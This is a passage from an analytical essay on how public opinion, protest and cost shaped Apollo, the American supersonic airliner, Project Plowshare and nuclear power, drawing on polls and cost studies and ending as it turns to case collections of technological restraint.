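| July 1969 | Apollo was worth the cost | 53% | Launius |
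| April 1970 | The landing was worth $4 billion a year for nine years | 39% | The New Atlantis |
| 1979 | The landing was worth the cost | 47% | Scientific American |
| 1989 | The landing was worth the cost | 77% | Scientific American |

Many of the poll questions that drew a majority against Apollo mentioned its cost. In a Gallup poll of May 1961, the programme was about twice as popular when the question left out the cost. Yet in July 1967 more people opposed the programme than supported it, even when the question didn't mention the cost. Launius also writes that about 80 per cent of Americans have favoured the existing level of space funding since 1965. That is hard to reconcile with his figures for the summer of 1965, when a third wanted to cut the space budget and 16 per cent wanted to raise it.

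Many people probably liked spaceflight but would rather have spent the money on something else. In 1965, when support was unusually high, the polling firm Harris asked people to choose between spending the $4 billion a year on space and spending it on each of several other uses. Between 51 and 58 per cent chose the other use each time.

Fear of a rival decided the matter for Kennedy but seems to have moved the public much less. Harris also asked whether people would continue the space programme if the Russians were not in space. The New Atlantis compared the answers with those to the usual question, whether the programme was worth its cost, and estimated that the rivalry had raised support only slightly. The comparison is rough because only one question mentioned money.

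Majority support for Apollo reached its high point in October 1965, close to the peak of employment on the project. This is the best evidence in these polls that working together on Apollo united the country, because support should then have grown with the workforce. But the majority did not last, and over the next three years the share who wanted to cut space spending rose from a third to 40 per cent, although the landing was getting closer.

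Approval of Apollo rose mainly after the country had finished paying for it. Scientific American suggests that nostalgia or the programme's success could explain the change. By 1989 many adults also had no memory of the arguments over the budget, and they could approve of Apollo without giving anything up. NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to about 1 per cent. The proportion of Americans who thought the country was spending too much on space fell from 59 per cent in 1973 to 24 per cent in 2021, but in a 2018 Pew poll only 13 per cent supported sending people back to the Moon as a top priority.

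### Why acquiescence was enough

Launius argues that a programme of exploration needs political leaders to actively agree to it and the public at least to acquiesce. Apollo had both. It cost four billion dollars a year, about $20 for each American, and hardly anyone lost sleep, land or health because of it. People could tell a pollster that the money was badly spent without ever writing to a senator about it. But the contractors and the districts around NASA's new centres had a great deal to lose if the programme was cut.

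The leaders were also unusually committed. Lyndon Johnson, who had led the Senate's inquiry after Sputnik, became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Webb sometimes urged members of Congress to fund Apollo as a tribute to Kennedy. He also lobbied for Johnson's civil rights bill as a personal favour, and used Johnson's gratitude to win support for NASA.

Public indifference allowed the government to complete the Moon landing Kennedy had promised, but gave it little reason to go further. NASA's budget began to fall in fiscal year 1966, three years before the landing, although actual spending peaked that year. In 1970 the agency cancelled the last three landings it had planned, and the final crew left the Moon in December 1972.

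Two other programmes of the same years suggest that a large project will not always go ahead, even if a president wants it and the public merely grumbles. Both had strong official backing but were stopped.

### The supersonic airliner

NASA engineers began work in 1958 on an airliner that would fly at least twice as fast as sound. Britain and France were considering one too, and Soviet successes in space had made the US government keener on ambitious aircraft. Kennedy approved development of a supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963. Boeing later won the contract for a 300-seat aircraft to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144.

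The main technical problem was noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound leaves a cone of shock waves behind it, and people on the ground hear a bang as the edge of the cone passes. Because the cone travels with the aircraft, everyone along the route hears it. In March 1962 an American B-58 bomber set a speed record flying from Los Angeles to New York and back, and its boom covered a strip 20 to 40 miles wide across the country.

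NASA's *Quieting the Boom* records 38,831 claims against the Air Force for sonic boom damage between 1956 and 1968, of which the service accepted 14,006 at least in part. Most were for broken glass or cracked plaster. Most Americans put up with occasional booms for national defence, but nobody knew whether they would accept them several times a day from airliners.

The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which managed the SST, tested public reaction to sonic booms in Oklahoma City. Between February and July 1964, aircraft produced 1,253 booms there, normally eight a day. The agency had chosen a friendly city. One local job in four was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). But the FAA did not ask residents or their elected officials for permission, and it received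 655 complaints in the first week.

*Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 residents. The interviewers presented their questions as a general survey about living in the area, so that people would not exaggerate or hide their feelings about the flights.

| Period in 1964 | Average boom under the flight path (pounds per square foot) | Seriously annoyed | Could learn to live with eight booms a day |
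|---|---|---|---|
| February to mid-April | 1.13 | 37% | Over 90% |
| Mid-April to mid-June | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| Mid-June to late July | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

The booms grew stronger as the test went on, so it is unclear how much of the extra annoyance came from the stronger booms and how much from people getting tired of them. The average boom was also weaker than the FAA had planned, and there were none at night. Complaints were a poor measure of feeling, since only one annoyed person in twelve contacted the agency and 70 per cent of residents did not know where to complain.

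Borsky found that 92 per cent of residents who thought the SST was essential to the country, and that local booms were necessary and did no damage, could accept the booms at the end of the test, compared with 57 per cent of those who held the opposite beliefs. A sense of national purpose seemed to make the noise more bearable, which fits the view that national projects unite people. However, people who disliked the noise may also have been more likely to decide that the country did not need the aircraft.

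Borsky emphasised that an overwhelming majority felt they could live with the booms, but more than a quarter of the people in a city that depended on aviation did not. A similar share across all the routes an airline might want to fly would have meant millions of angry people.

In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Environmental groups joined the campaign and warned that exhaust from a large fleet of supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer or change the climate. Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat known for attacking wasteful spending, led the opposition in Congress.

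The cost was equally open to criticism. The government expected to invest $1.3 billion and recover it through royalties. In the Congressional Record (1971), Congressman Brooks pointed out that the contract guaranteed repayment only if the aircraft met certain specifications, such as titanium construction and a cruising speed of at least 2.2 times the speed of sound. Some specialists had doubted the SST from the start. Richard Whitcomb, one of NASA's leading aerodynamicists, had stopped working on it because he thought it would never be a practical commercial aircraft.

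President Richard Nixon appealed to national pride in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*. He linked the aircraft to America's technological leadership and promised not to put it into production until the government had dealt with all environmental concerns.

Congress had supported the programme for a decade, but in 1970, an election year, the SST became a national issue. That December the Senate voted 52 to 41 to end the funding, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). The House disagreed, and a compromise extended the funding until March. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 against the aircraft. Six days later the Senate also rejected it, 51 to 46, despite what The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* describes as pressure from the administration, labour and industry. Nixon had personally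 lobbied wavering senators, but Time's *How the SST Died* reports that 17 Republicans voted against him.

Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers and closed the Seattle factory where it had been building a prototype. In May the House voted 201 to 195 to revive the project, but the Senate refused again a week later, by 58 to 37.

No one can say whether noise, the environment or money ended the SST project. It would have survived the March vote in the House if six members had switched sides, so any of the three could have been decisive. The timing suggests that the campaign mattered, since Congress turned against the project only after it had become a public controversy. But the estimated cost was rising during the same years, and a senator who really objected to the subsidy could cite the ozone layer as the reason for voting no.

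Presenting the SST as a contest the country had to win did not save it. Losing the contest turned out to do the country little harm. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed many of the routes either aircraft could have flown.

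### Project Plowshare

Project Plowshare was an American programme to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Atomic Energy Commission announced it in June 1958 and named it after the biblical line about beating swords into ploughshares. Its supporters hoped to dig harbours and canals, store natural gas underground and release gas from dense rock. Edward Teller, who championed it, told Alaskans in 1959, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card."

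The first big scheme, Project Chariot, would have used a row of buried bombs to blast out a harbour at Cape Thompson in north-west Alaska. Designers first proposed hydrogen bombs with a total yield of about 2.4 megatons, then reduced the yield to 460 kilotons and finally to 280. Teller imagined exporting coal through the harbour, although the coal lay on the far side of a mountain range.

The historian Scott Kaufman explains in Popular Science's *When the U.S. almost nuked Alaska* that Chariot was also a trial for a new canal across Central America. An enemy could have closed the Panama Canal by destroying one of its locks, but a canal at sea level would not have needed locks. This was the nearest Chariot came to a military justification, and it depended on another project that might never happen.

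The Inupiat village of Point Hope was 32 miles from the site, and its people hunted caribou on the land, but officials called it a barren wasteland far from any human habitation. The villagers knew what had happened to the islanders near Bikini after the Bravo test. They set up a village council and wrote letters of protest, according to *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023). At a meeting in March 1960, Kitty Kinneeveauk told commission officials that they would not like to see their own homeland blasted by people who lived somewhere else.

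Biologists provided the strongest argument against the project. Lichens take up fallout, caribou eat the lichens, and the Inupiat ate the caribou. Under pressure, the commission paid for 42 environmental studies of the area. According to the University of Alaska's *Look before detonating nukes*, the university received $107,000 to investigate the effects and gave Teller an honorary doctorate in the same year.

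Three of the researchers, Leslie Viereck, William Pruitt and Don Foote, came to believe that the commission or the university was distorting their findings. David Norton's review of Dan O'Neill's history *The Firecracker Boys* (1994) describes how Viereck resigned and the dissent spread. In spring 1961 the Alaska Conservation Society posted 1,000 copies of a bulletin attacking the scheme. The Sierra Club, a national conservation group, devoted much of its May 1961 bulletin to Chariot. Barry Commoner, who was already campaigning against fallout in St Louis, took up the evidence about caribou.

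The commission quietly dropped Chariot in the summer of 1962. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site* (2022) attributes the cancellation to strong public opposition. An engineer who worked on Chariot and still defended it decades later largely agrees, which makes the explanation more credible. In an interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he blames three scientists for arousing the villagers and says the harbour would have brought them jobs.

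Besides the opposition, another reason was that the commission had learned much of what it wanted to know about digging craters from Sedan, a test in July 1962 in which it exploded a 104-kiloton bomb in Nevada. Sedan also produced five times as much fallout as the commission had predicted. The engineer insisted that Chariot's radiation would have stayed underground, but this is hard to believe because the explosions were meant to throw rock out of the ground.

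The rest of Plowshare continued for more than a decade. Congress provided $17.5 million in 1964 to study a new canal, but surveys suggested that up to 30,000 people along the route might have to leave their homes. The Limited Test Ban Treaty also prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders. *The Nuclear Testing Program* concludes that excavation ended because the public would not have accepted any level of radioactivity.

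The commission then concentrated on natural gas. Between 1967 and 1973 it carried out three tests with private companies, one in New Mexico and two in Colorado. The first two explosions increased the flow of gas, but the gas was radioactive and the companies never sold any. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the tests had cost about $82 million by 1974, and 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of that. Cost alone would probably have ended the gas tests.

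Local opposition had a clearer effect in Pennsylvania, where the Columbia Gas company wanted to use a 24-kiloton bomb to create an underground gas store. One newspaper reported that the finished site would employ "2 to 4 men". Opponents gathered 4,600 signatures, and hostile questions at a public meeting in April 1968 lasted more than three and a half hours. The company withdrew its application within three months.

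In November 1974, 58 per cent of Colorado voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires a statewide vote before any nuclear explosion in the state. The last test had taken place 18 months earlier, so the amendment could only prevent further tests. Colorado Public Radio's *Want to Trigger a Nuke in Colorado* (2019) notes that much of the support came from the Denver area, but both counties where the tests took place also voted in favour. Plowshare lost its funding in the mid-1970s, and the government formally ended it in 1977.

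The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 explosions of this kind, the last in 1988. It had no independent campaigners to oppose them and no private companies that needed a profit, so the comparison fits either explanation of Plowshare's failure.

### What separated the three projects

All three programmes had government money, confident engineers and an appeal to national greatness. They differed in whom they harmed, whom they paid and how closely they were tied to the Cold War.

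| | Apollo | Supersonic airliner | Plowshare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the nuisance | Taxpayers, about $20 each a year | People under the flight paths | People near the explosions |
| Who gained | Contractors and NASA centres in many states | Boeing, its suppliers, airlines and their passengers | Weapons laboratories and, they hoped, gas companies |
| Security case | Prestige in the contest with the Soviet Union | Weak | Weak, apart from the canal |
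| Outcome | Six landings, then cuts | Congress ended it before the first flight | 27 tests but no commercial use |

The most important difference was probably that the SST and Plowshare would have imposed noise or radiation on particular people who had not agreed to it, while Apollo cost everyone a little money. Involuntary harm of this kind tends to arouse dread. It also gives people a reason to organise, because they know they would be affected and have a specific project to stop.

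A strong security case can outweigh the nuisance a project causes. The Air Force kept making sonic booms over American towns and paying for the broken windows while Congress refused to fund a supersonic airliner that would make the same noise. The government also kept testing weapons underground in Nevada long after it gave up on using nuclear explosions to extract natural gas. These military programmes are better comparisons than Apollo because they caused harm similar to that of the stopped projects but for a different purpose, although airliners would have made sonic booms far more often than bombers did.

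Jobs helped but were not enough to save a project. The SST was stopped even though a major employer and the unions supported it. Plowshare offered local people almost nothing, as the Pennsylvania headline showed. Apollo's contracts were more useful politically because they reached so many places and nobody living nearby had a strong reason to want the work to stop.

The crucial decisions on the three projects also came at different times. Congress approved most of Apollo's money before 1967, but voted on the SST after the first Earth Day in April 1970. By then, environmental groups were much stronger and the Vietnam War had damaged trust in government. Apollo might have struggled too if a president had proposed it in 1971. But the commission abandoned Chariot in 1962, while Congress was still rapidly increasing NASA's budget, so the change in public mood cannot be the whole explanation.

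## Whether protest or cost held back nuclear power

When Congress rejected the supersonic airliner in 1971, American electricity companies were already running nuclear power stations and had ordered dozens more. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. The United States has never had many more than 100 reactors.

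Many supporters of nuclear power argue that protesters and frightened voters won rules that made reactors slow and expensive to build, and that these rules halted a useful technology. Others reply that reactors were already too expensive, and demand for electricity too weak, before most people feared nuclear power. The two explanations are hard to separate because fear can raise costs. When a company cancels a reactor to save money, public fear may have helped make the reactor unaffordable.

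### The American sequence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963–67 | Manufacturers offer reactors at fixed "turnkey" prices, and orders take off |
| 1967–68 | Plant costs rise by 15 to 20 per cent in a year |
| 1971 | A federal court orders the Atomic Energy Commission to review each plant's environmental effects properly |
| 1973 | Orders peak at about 40 reactors, and the oil crisis begins |
| 1974–78 | Orders collapse and cancellations mount; 1978 brings the last new order for 30 years |
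| March 1979 | A reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melts down |
| 1980s | Companies cancel more plants and finish others years late |
| April 1986 | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine |

Costs began to rise before there was much protest. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes an Atomic Energy Commission report on the 1967–68 increase. Higher labour and material costs, which affected every kind of power station, added about 6 per cent. Higher borrowing costs and longer expected construction times also contributed.

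The collapse in orders also came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations had happened by then. Electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until 1973 but less than half as fast for the rest of the decade, so companies needed fewer new power stations of any kind. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

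Opponents had been challenging individual plants since the 1960s, so protest could have contributed to the fall in orders. But most voters were not yet hostile to nuclear power. In 1976, when orders were already collapsing, seven states voted on measures to restrict it, and all seven rejected them by clear margins.

Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it made matters much worse for unfinished plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and added new requirements. Pielke writes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely needed 150 to 200. The inflation-adjusted cost, excluding interest, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the accident.

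### How opposition becomes cost

Protesters could rarely stop an American plant outright. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany of an appeals court permanently revoking a nuclear licence.

Delay was easier to achieve, because an American company needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it, and opponents could demand a hearing at both stages. A hearing might expose a real safety problem, which the regulator then had to address at other plants too. If a rule changed during construction, engineers had to redraw their plans and workers had to redo finished work. In 1988 a US government cost database attributed rising costs to the spread of safety rules, constant redesign, managers' preoccupation with inspections and the resulting low morale.

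Local politicians could add to the delay. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, compared power stations around the world and found that nuclear plants in democracies cost more where local governments had greater autonomy.

Delay is expensive because a company borrows money throughout construction but earns nothing until the plant opens. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor costs $2 billion in labour and materials, which the company borrows in equal amounts at the start of each year of construction. The unpaid interest is added to its debt.

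| Schedule | Debt at opening, 5% interest | Debt at opening, 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Built in five years | $2.32 billion | $2.69 billion |
| Built slowly over ten years | $2.64 billion | $3.51 billion |
| Built in five years, then idle for five | $2.96 billion | $4.33 billion |

At 10 per cent interest, leaving the finished plant idle for five years adds $1.64 billion to the debt. Slow construction adds less interest because the company borrows some of the money later. Opponents therefore do the most financial harm when they delay a finished plant. At 5 per cent, the same five idle years would add only $0.64 billion. The high interest rates of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which protesters did not cause, therefore made every delay more expensive.

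Interest rose from about 35 per cent of the total cost of American nuclear plants begun in the mid-1960s to about 65 per cent for those begun a decade later, according to Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, is the extreme case. In 1983, when it was nearly complete, the county government decided that people could not safely evacuate the area in an accident, and refused to take part in any evacuation plan. The governor supported the county. The owner had spent more than $5 billion by 1989, when it agreed to close the plant without ever running it commercially. Opposition stopped Shoreham, but the project was already many times over budget when the county acted.

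### What the cost studies found

Economists usually measure whether an industry is getting better at building something by its learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. If a reactor's cost per kilowatt is *a* × *x*^*b*, where *x* is the capacity built so far, the learning rate is 1 − 2^*b*. When *b* is −0.38, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by about 23 per cent.

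Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated learning rates for seven countries that had built 58 per cent of the world's power reactors. He used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each reactor were built in a single night. He found that as the world's total nuclear capacity grew, these costs fell at first, then began to rise in the late 1960s in the United States and a few years later elsewhere.

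| Country | Learning rate before the reversal | Learning rate after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |

A rate of −94 per cent means the cost of an American reactor nearly doubled each time world capacity doubled. The seventh country, South Korea, started building in 1972 and had a learning rate of 33 per cent.

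Lang estimated that if the early rates had continued, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt by 2015 instead of $3,881. If construction had also kept accelerating, nuclear power could have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent about 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution. He did not investigate why costs began to rise, but suggested that the likely root cause was growing concern about safety, "fanned by the anti-nuclear protest movement", and the laws and regulations that followed.

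His data came from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which gives figures for 349 reactors. Koomey and colleagues objected that the earliest American reactors were demonstration plants, some producing only tens of megawatts, and so a poor guide to the cost of 1,000-megawatt ones. They also objected that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs, and that the South Korean figures came from the national nuclear company and nobody had audited them independently. They doubted that a worldwide learning rate means much for a technology that companies build on site under different national rules.

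These criticisms weaken the evidence for the early fall in costs more than the evidence for the later rise. Critics also object that the figures leave out interest, but this omission makes the later rise look smaller than it was. Lang's alternative history depends on the early fall, which partly reflects the turnkey plants of the 1960s. Devanney, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, takes their low prices as proof that reactors can be cheap, since only one of them cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money. But the manufacturers are generally thought to have lost money on these contracts, so the prices may not show what the plants cost to build. Lang also had to extend the early trend through almost four more doublings of capacity. A reactor contains a great deal of concrete, steel and skilled labour, and it is hard to see how these could have kept getting cheaper at that rate.

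Lang has better evidence that something particular to nuclear power went wrong. In the journal version of his paper, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, he notes that American reactors begun in 1978 cost about seven times as much as those begun in 1968, while the cost of coal plants less than doubled. General inflation in wages and materials can't explain that difference. Nuclear safety rules could, but so could the difficulty of managing much larger and more complicated projects.

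Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They first examined 107 American plants and found a learning rate of −115 per cent. Costs rose even among plants with the same standard reactor design. For three of the four designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. Workers also became less productive, installing steel about 40 per cent more slowly and concrete about 50 per cent more slowly, and productivity fell sharply just after Three Mile Island. In one survey, skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or another crew was in the way.

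To estimate the effect of regulation, the team studied the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. That cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering directly with construction, another 30 per cent to research and redesign, and the remaining 40 per cent or so to a general decline in performance on site.

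The 30 per cent figure probably underestimates how much safety concerns contributed overall. Much of the redesign was also meant to improve safety, and the researchers accept that regulation may have indirectly worsened performance on site. The shares also depend on their judgement of what caused each change. The containment building made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, and the comparison starts in 1976, after American costs had been rising for several years.

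Korzekwa (2023) gives a much larger figure in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a summary of AI Impacts' case studies, writing that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. That is close to the whole rise in cost since the 1960s, so construction inflation, larger designs, poor management and the artificially low prices of the early plants would together explain almost none of it. Korzekwa cites Lang's paper, but Lang measured the change in costs, not how much of it regulation caused. Korzekwa also warns that the summary sounds more confident than he is.

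His argument about learning is more convincing. When opposition reduces the number of plants, builders get less practice, so the next plant costs more and is harder to justify. Scientific American describes the same problem, in which a shortage of trained workers leads to more mistakes that take time to correct. Poor economics would have the same effect, since builders also lose practice when a company cancels a reactor to save money.

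### France, West Germany and Italy

If fear determined how much nuclear power countries built, those that reacted differently to the same accidents should have built different amounts. Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and argued that their success depended on political institutions as well as on how many people were angry. He examined how easily outsiders could influence decisions and how well the government could carry them out.

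| | Government could carry out its policy | Opponents could obstruct its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open to outside influence | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to outside influence | France | West Germany |

Opponents in open political systems worked mainly through elections, hearings and lawsuits, while those in closed systems were more likely to occupy sites and clash with the police. Whether they changed anything depended largely on how easily they could obstruct the government.

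France decided on nuclear power quickly and with little public debate. In March 1974, a few months after the oil crisis began, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to start 13 large reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on it. A single state-owned company, Électricité de France, built long series of nearly identical reactors. Tens of thousands of people protested at Creys-Malville in July 1977, and one died in fighting with the police, but construction continued.

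The Three Mile Island accident made little difference to French support for nuclear power. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that more than three-quarters of French people thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not learn the truth about it. Yet 45 per cent wanted the nuclear programme to continue and 37 per cent did not, a slightly better result for the government than before the accident. By 1989 France was generating 75 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

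French costs still rose, although protest had little influence on the programme. By Lang's measure, they rose much more slowly than in the United States or West Germany, where opponents could more easily obstruct the government. This fits the view that protest adds to cost, but France also had standard designs, cheap state finance and one experienced builder. The comparison suggests that costs were likely to rise somewhat anywhere, and that several kinds of institution determined how much they rose.

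In West Germany, local people occupied a proposed reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and the plant was never built. The anti-nuclear movement helped to create the Green party, which entered the national parliament in 1983. Companies began building their last new reactors in the early 1980s, when costs were also rising steeply, so either protest or cost could explain why no more followed.

Germany's later reactor closures fit only the protest explanation. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed her decision within days of the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Eight reactors closed that year, and the last three closed in April 2023. Their owners had paid for them long before, so construction costs could not have been the reason. *The Political Economic Determinants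 of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) that the closures after Fukushima cost German society three to eight billion euros a year, largely because power stations burned more fossil fuel.

After Chernobyl, a huge demonstration at Montalto di Castro led the Italian government to halt construction of a plant there. In a referendum in November 1987, almost 80 per cent voted to repeal laws that had helped the government to build reactors. Closing existing plants was not on the ballot, but all had shut by 1990. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes a programme already in serious trouble and suggests that politicians may have used the vote to escape from it. Even if they did, Chernobyl determined when the programme ended and made it very hard to restart. A later government planned new reactors, but about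 94 per cent of those who voted rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

Kitschelt considered another explanation for the differences between countries, that governments without strong oil companies protect nuclear power because they need it more. This fits France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries and still retreated. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared the American, French and West German movements and found Kitschelt's own theory too simple. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl and found that public opinion and disagreements among leaders mattered as well as institutions. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* compares public opinion, protest and Green parties, and concludes that neither a critical public nor large protests are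 enough to change nuclear policy.

### Construction after Chernobyl

In the 15 years before Chernobyl, companies and governments around the world connected an average of about 20 new reactors a year. Five years after the accident, the average had fallen to four. Makarin and colleagues asked how much of the decline Chernobyl caused, and why the decline was steepest in democracies.

One study used data on the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant. It compared the yearly change in each country's number of working reactors before and after 1986, then repeated the comparison adjusting for income or for the country's long-term trend. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year per country. In the other 19, the estimates ranged from no change to a fall of 0.3.

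Makarin and colleagues think that companies and unions in the fossil-fuel industry took advantage of public fear. They examined about 37,000 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members voted against nuclear power more often when they had received more fossil-fuel donations, especially on close votes. American newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues.

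This is good evidence that interest groups exploited the accident, but weaker evidence that the accident caused the decline in construction. A large reactor takes many years to build, so the number of new reactors opening in the late 1980s depended mostly on decisions made in the 1970s. Lang found that construction starts worldwide had peaked in 1976, ten years before Chernobyl. American companies had ordered no reactors since 1978, so votes in Congress after 1986 could not have caused the halt in orders. A comparison of the years before and after 1986 also includes the effects of other changes at about that time, such as slower growth in electricity use and a collapse in the price of oil.

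An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, partly resolves the timing problem by attributing the decline in democracies to longer delays at plants already under construction, which an accident could cause immediately. It also reports a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. This supports the lobbying explanation, but those countries also had cheaper alternatives to nuclear power.

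Growing demand for electricity explains much of nuclear power's earlier expansion. A study of the 70 largest countries, summarised by Lund University, found that between the 1960s and 1980s nuclear power reached almost every rich or large country where electricity use was growing fast, except those with very large fossil-fuel resources. By the 1990s few such markets remained. Most early builders were democracies, so democracies would probably have slowed down first even without Chernobyl. Countries planning their first reactors may have other motives. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, found that they tend to lack democratic freedoms and have little economic reason to build.

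Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in nuclear power after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but they warn readers not to take the number literally. The estimate assumes that the accident caused the whole decline, which is unlikely because construction starts had already fallen before the accident.

### How long the fear has lasted

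Public support for nuclear power usually falls after an accident and recovers later. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view fell from 35 to 22 per cent after Chernobyl, but parliament approved a new reactor in 2002. In Ukraine, where the accident happened, parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new plants in 1990 after mass demonstrations, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. It lifted the ban in 1993, when the newly independent country was short of energy.

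Gallup found that 62 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2010, the year before Fukushima, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. These cases suggest that opposition after an accident can fade within about 15 years, or sooner if people badly need the electricity. Italy's second referendum shows how quickly a new accident can revive opposition.

Dread of nuclear power may fade more slowly than opposition to it. Nuclear power still had the highest dread score in the 2013 repeat of Slovic's survey. People who dislike reactors may accept them when they worry more about something else, such as climate change or, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, imported gas.

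Governments have followed. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government approved a draft law to allow nuclear power again. In December 2025 the assembly of Niigata in Japan backed its governor's decision to let a reactor restart at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which is owned by the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

American technology companies have become important customers for nuclear power because their AI data centres need large amounts of electricity. Pendleton describes Microsoft's agreement in late 2024 to buy more than 800 megawatts from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, and Google's agreement to buy power from a series of small reactors, the first of which the developer hopes to have running by 2030. The Three Mile Island reactor was undamaged when the one beside it melted down, and it ran for decades after the accident. It closed in 2019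 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas, not because of public fear, and it is restarting because Microsoft will pay enough for its power.

New reactors remain very expensive. The two that opened at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. They had federal support and met little of the protest common in the 1970s. *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables?* (2023) reports that costs had quadrupled at Flamanville 3 in France and had tripled over 17 years of construction at Olkiluoto 3, the reactor Finland approved in 2002. Past fear may still have contributed to these costs, because the long gap in orders left few experienced builders and many safety rules date from earlier accidents. But if opposition had been the main obstacle, costs should have fallen as it weakened.

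China has built reactors steadily over this period. It produced 488 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 2025, up from almost none in the early 1990s, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a version of Pielke's analysis. American output has hardly changed since 2006. In October 2025 the US government agreed a plan with the owners of the manufacturer Westinghouse for at least $80 billion of new reactors, but the plan was not an order for particular plants.

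Support in national polls does not guarantee support near a proposed reactor. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that local people may oppose new plants if they bear the risks and get few of the economic benefits. The government's haste could also revive distrust. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering, who supports nuclear power, points to President Donald Trump's dismissal of a nuclear regulatory commissioner in 2025 and to political pressure on the commission. She argues that people could turn against the technology again if they stop believing that the regulator is independent.

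## How often technologies have been held back, and at what stage

Nuclear power grew far less than its planners expected, and Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner before it flew. These cases show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is. Since 2022, Matthijs Maas, the research group AI Impacts and the researcher Charlie Harrison have each collected cases of restraint, mainly to judge whether anyone could slow AI development.

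### Three collections

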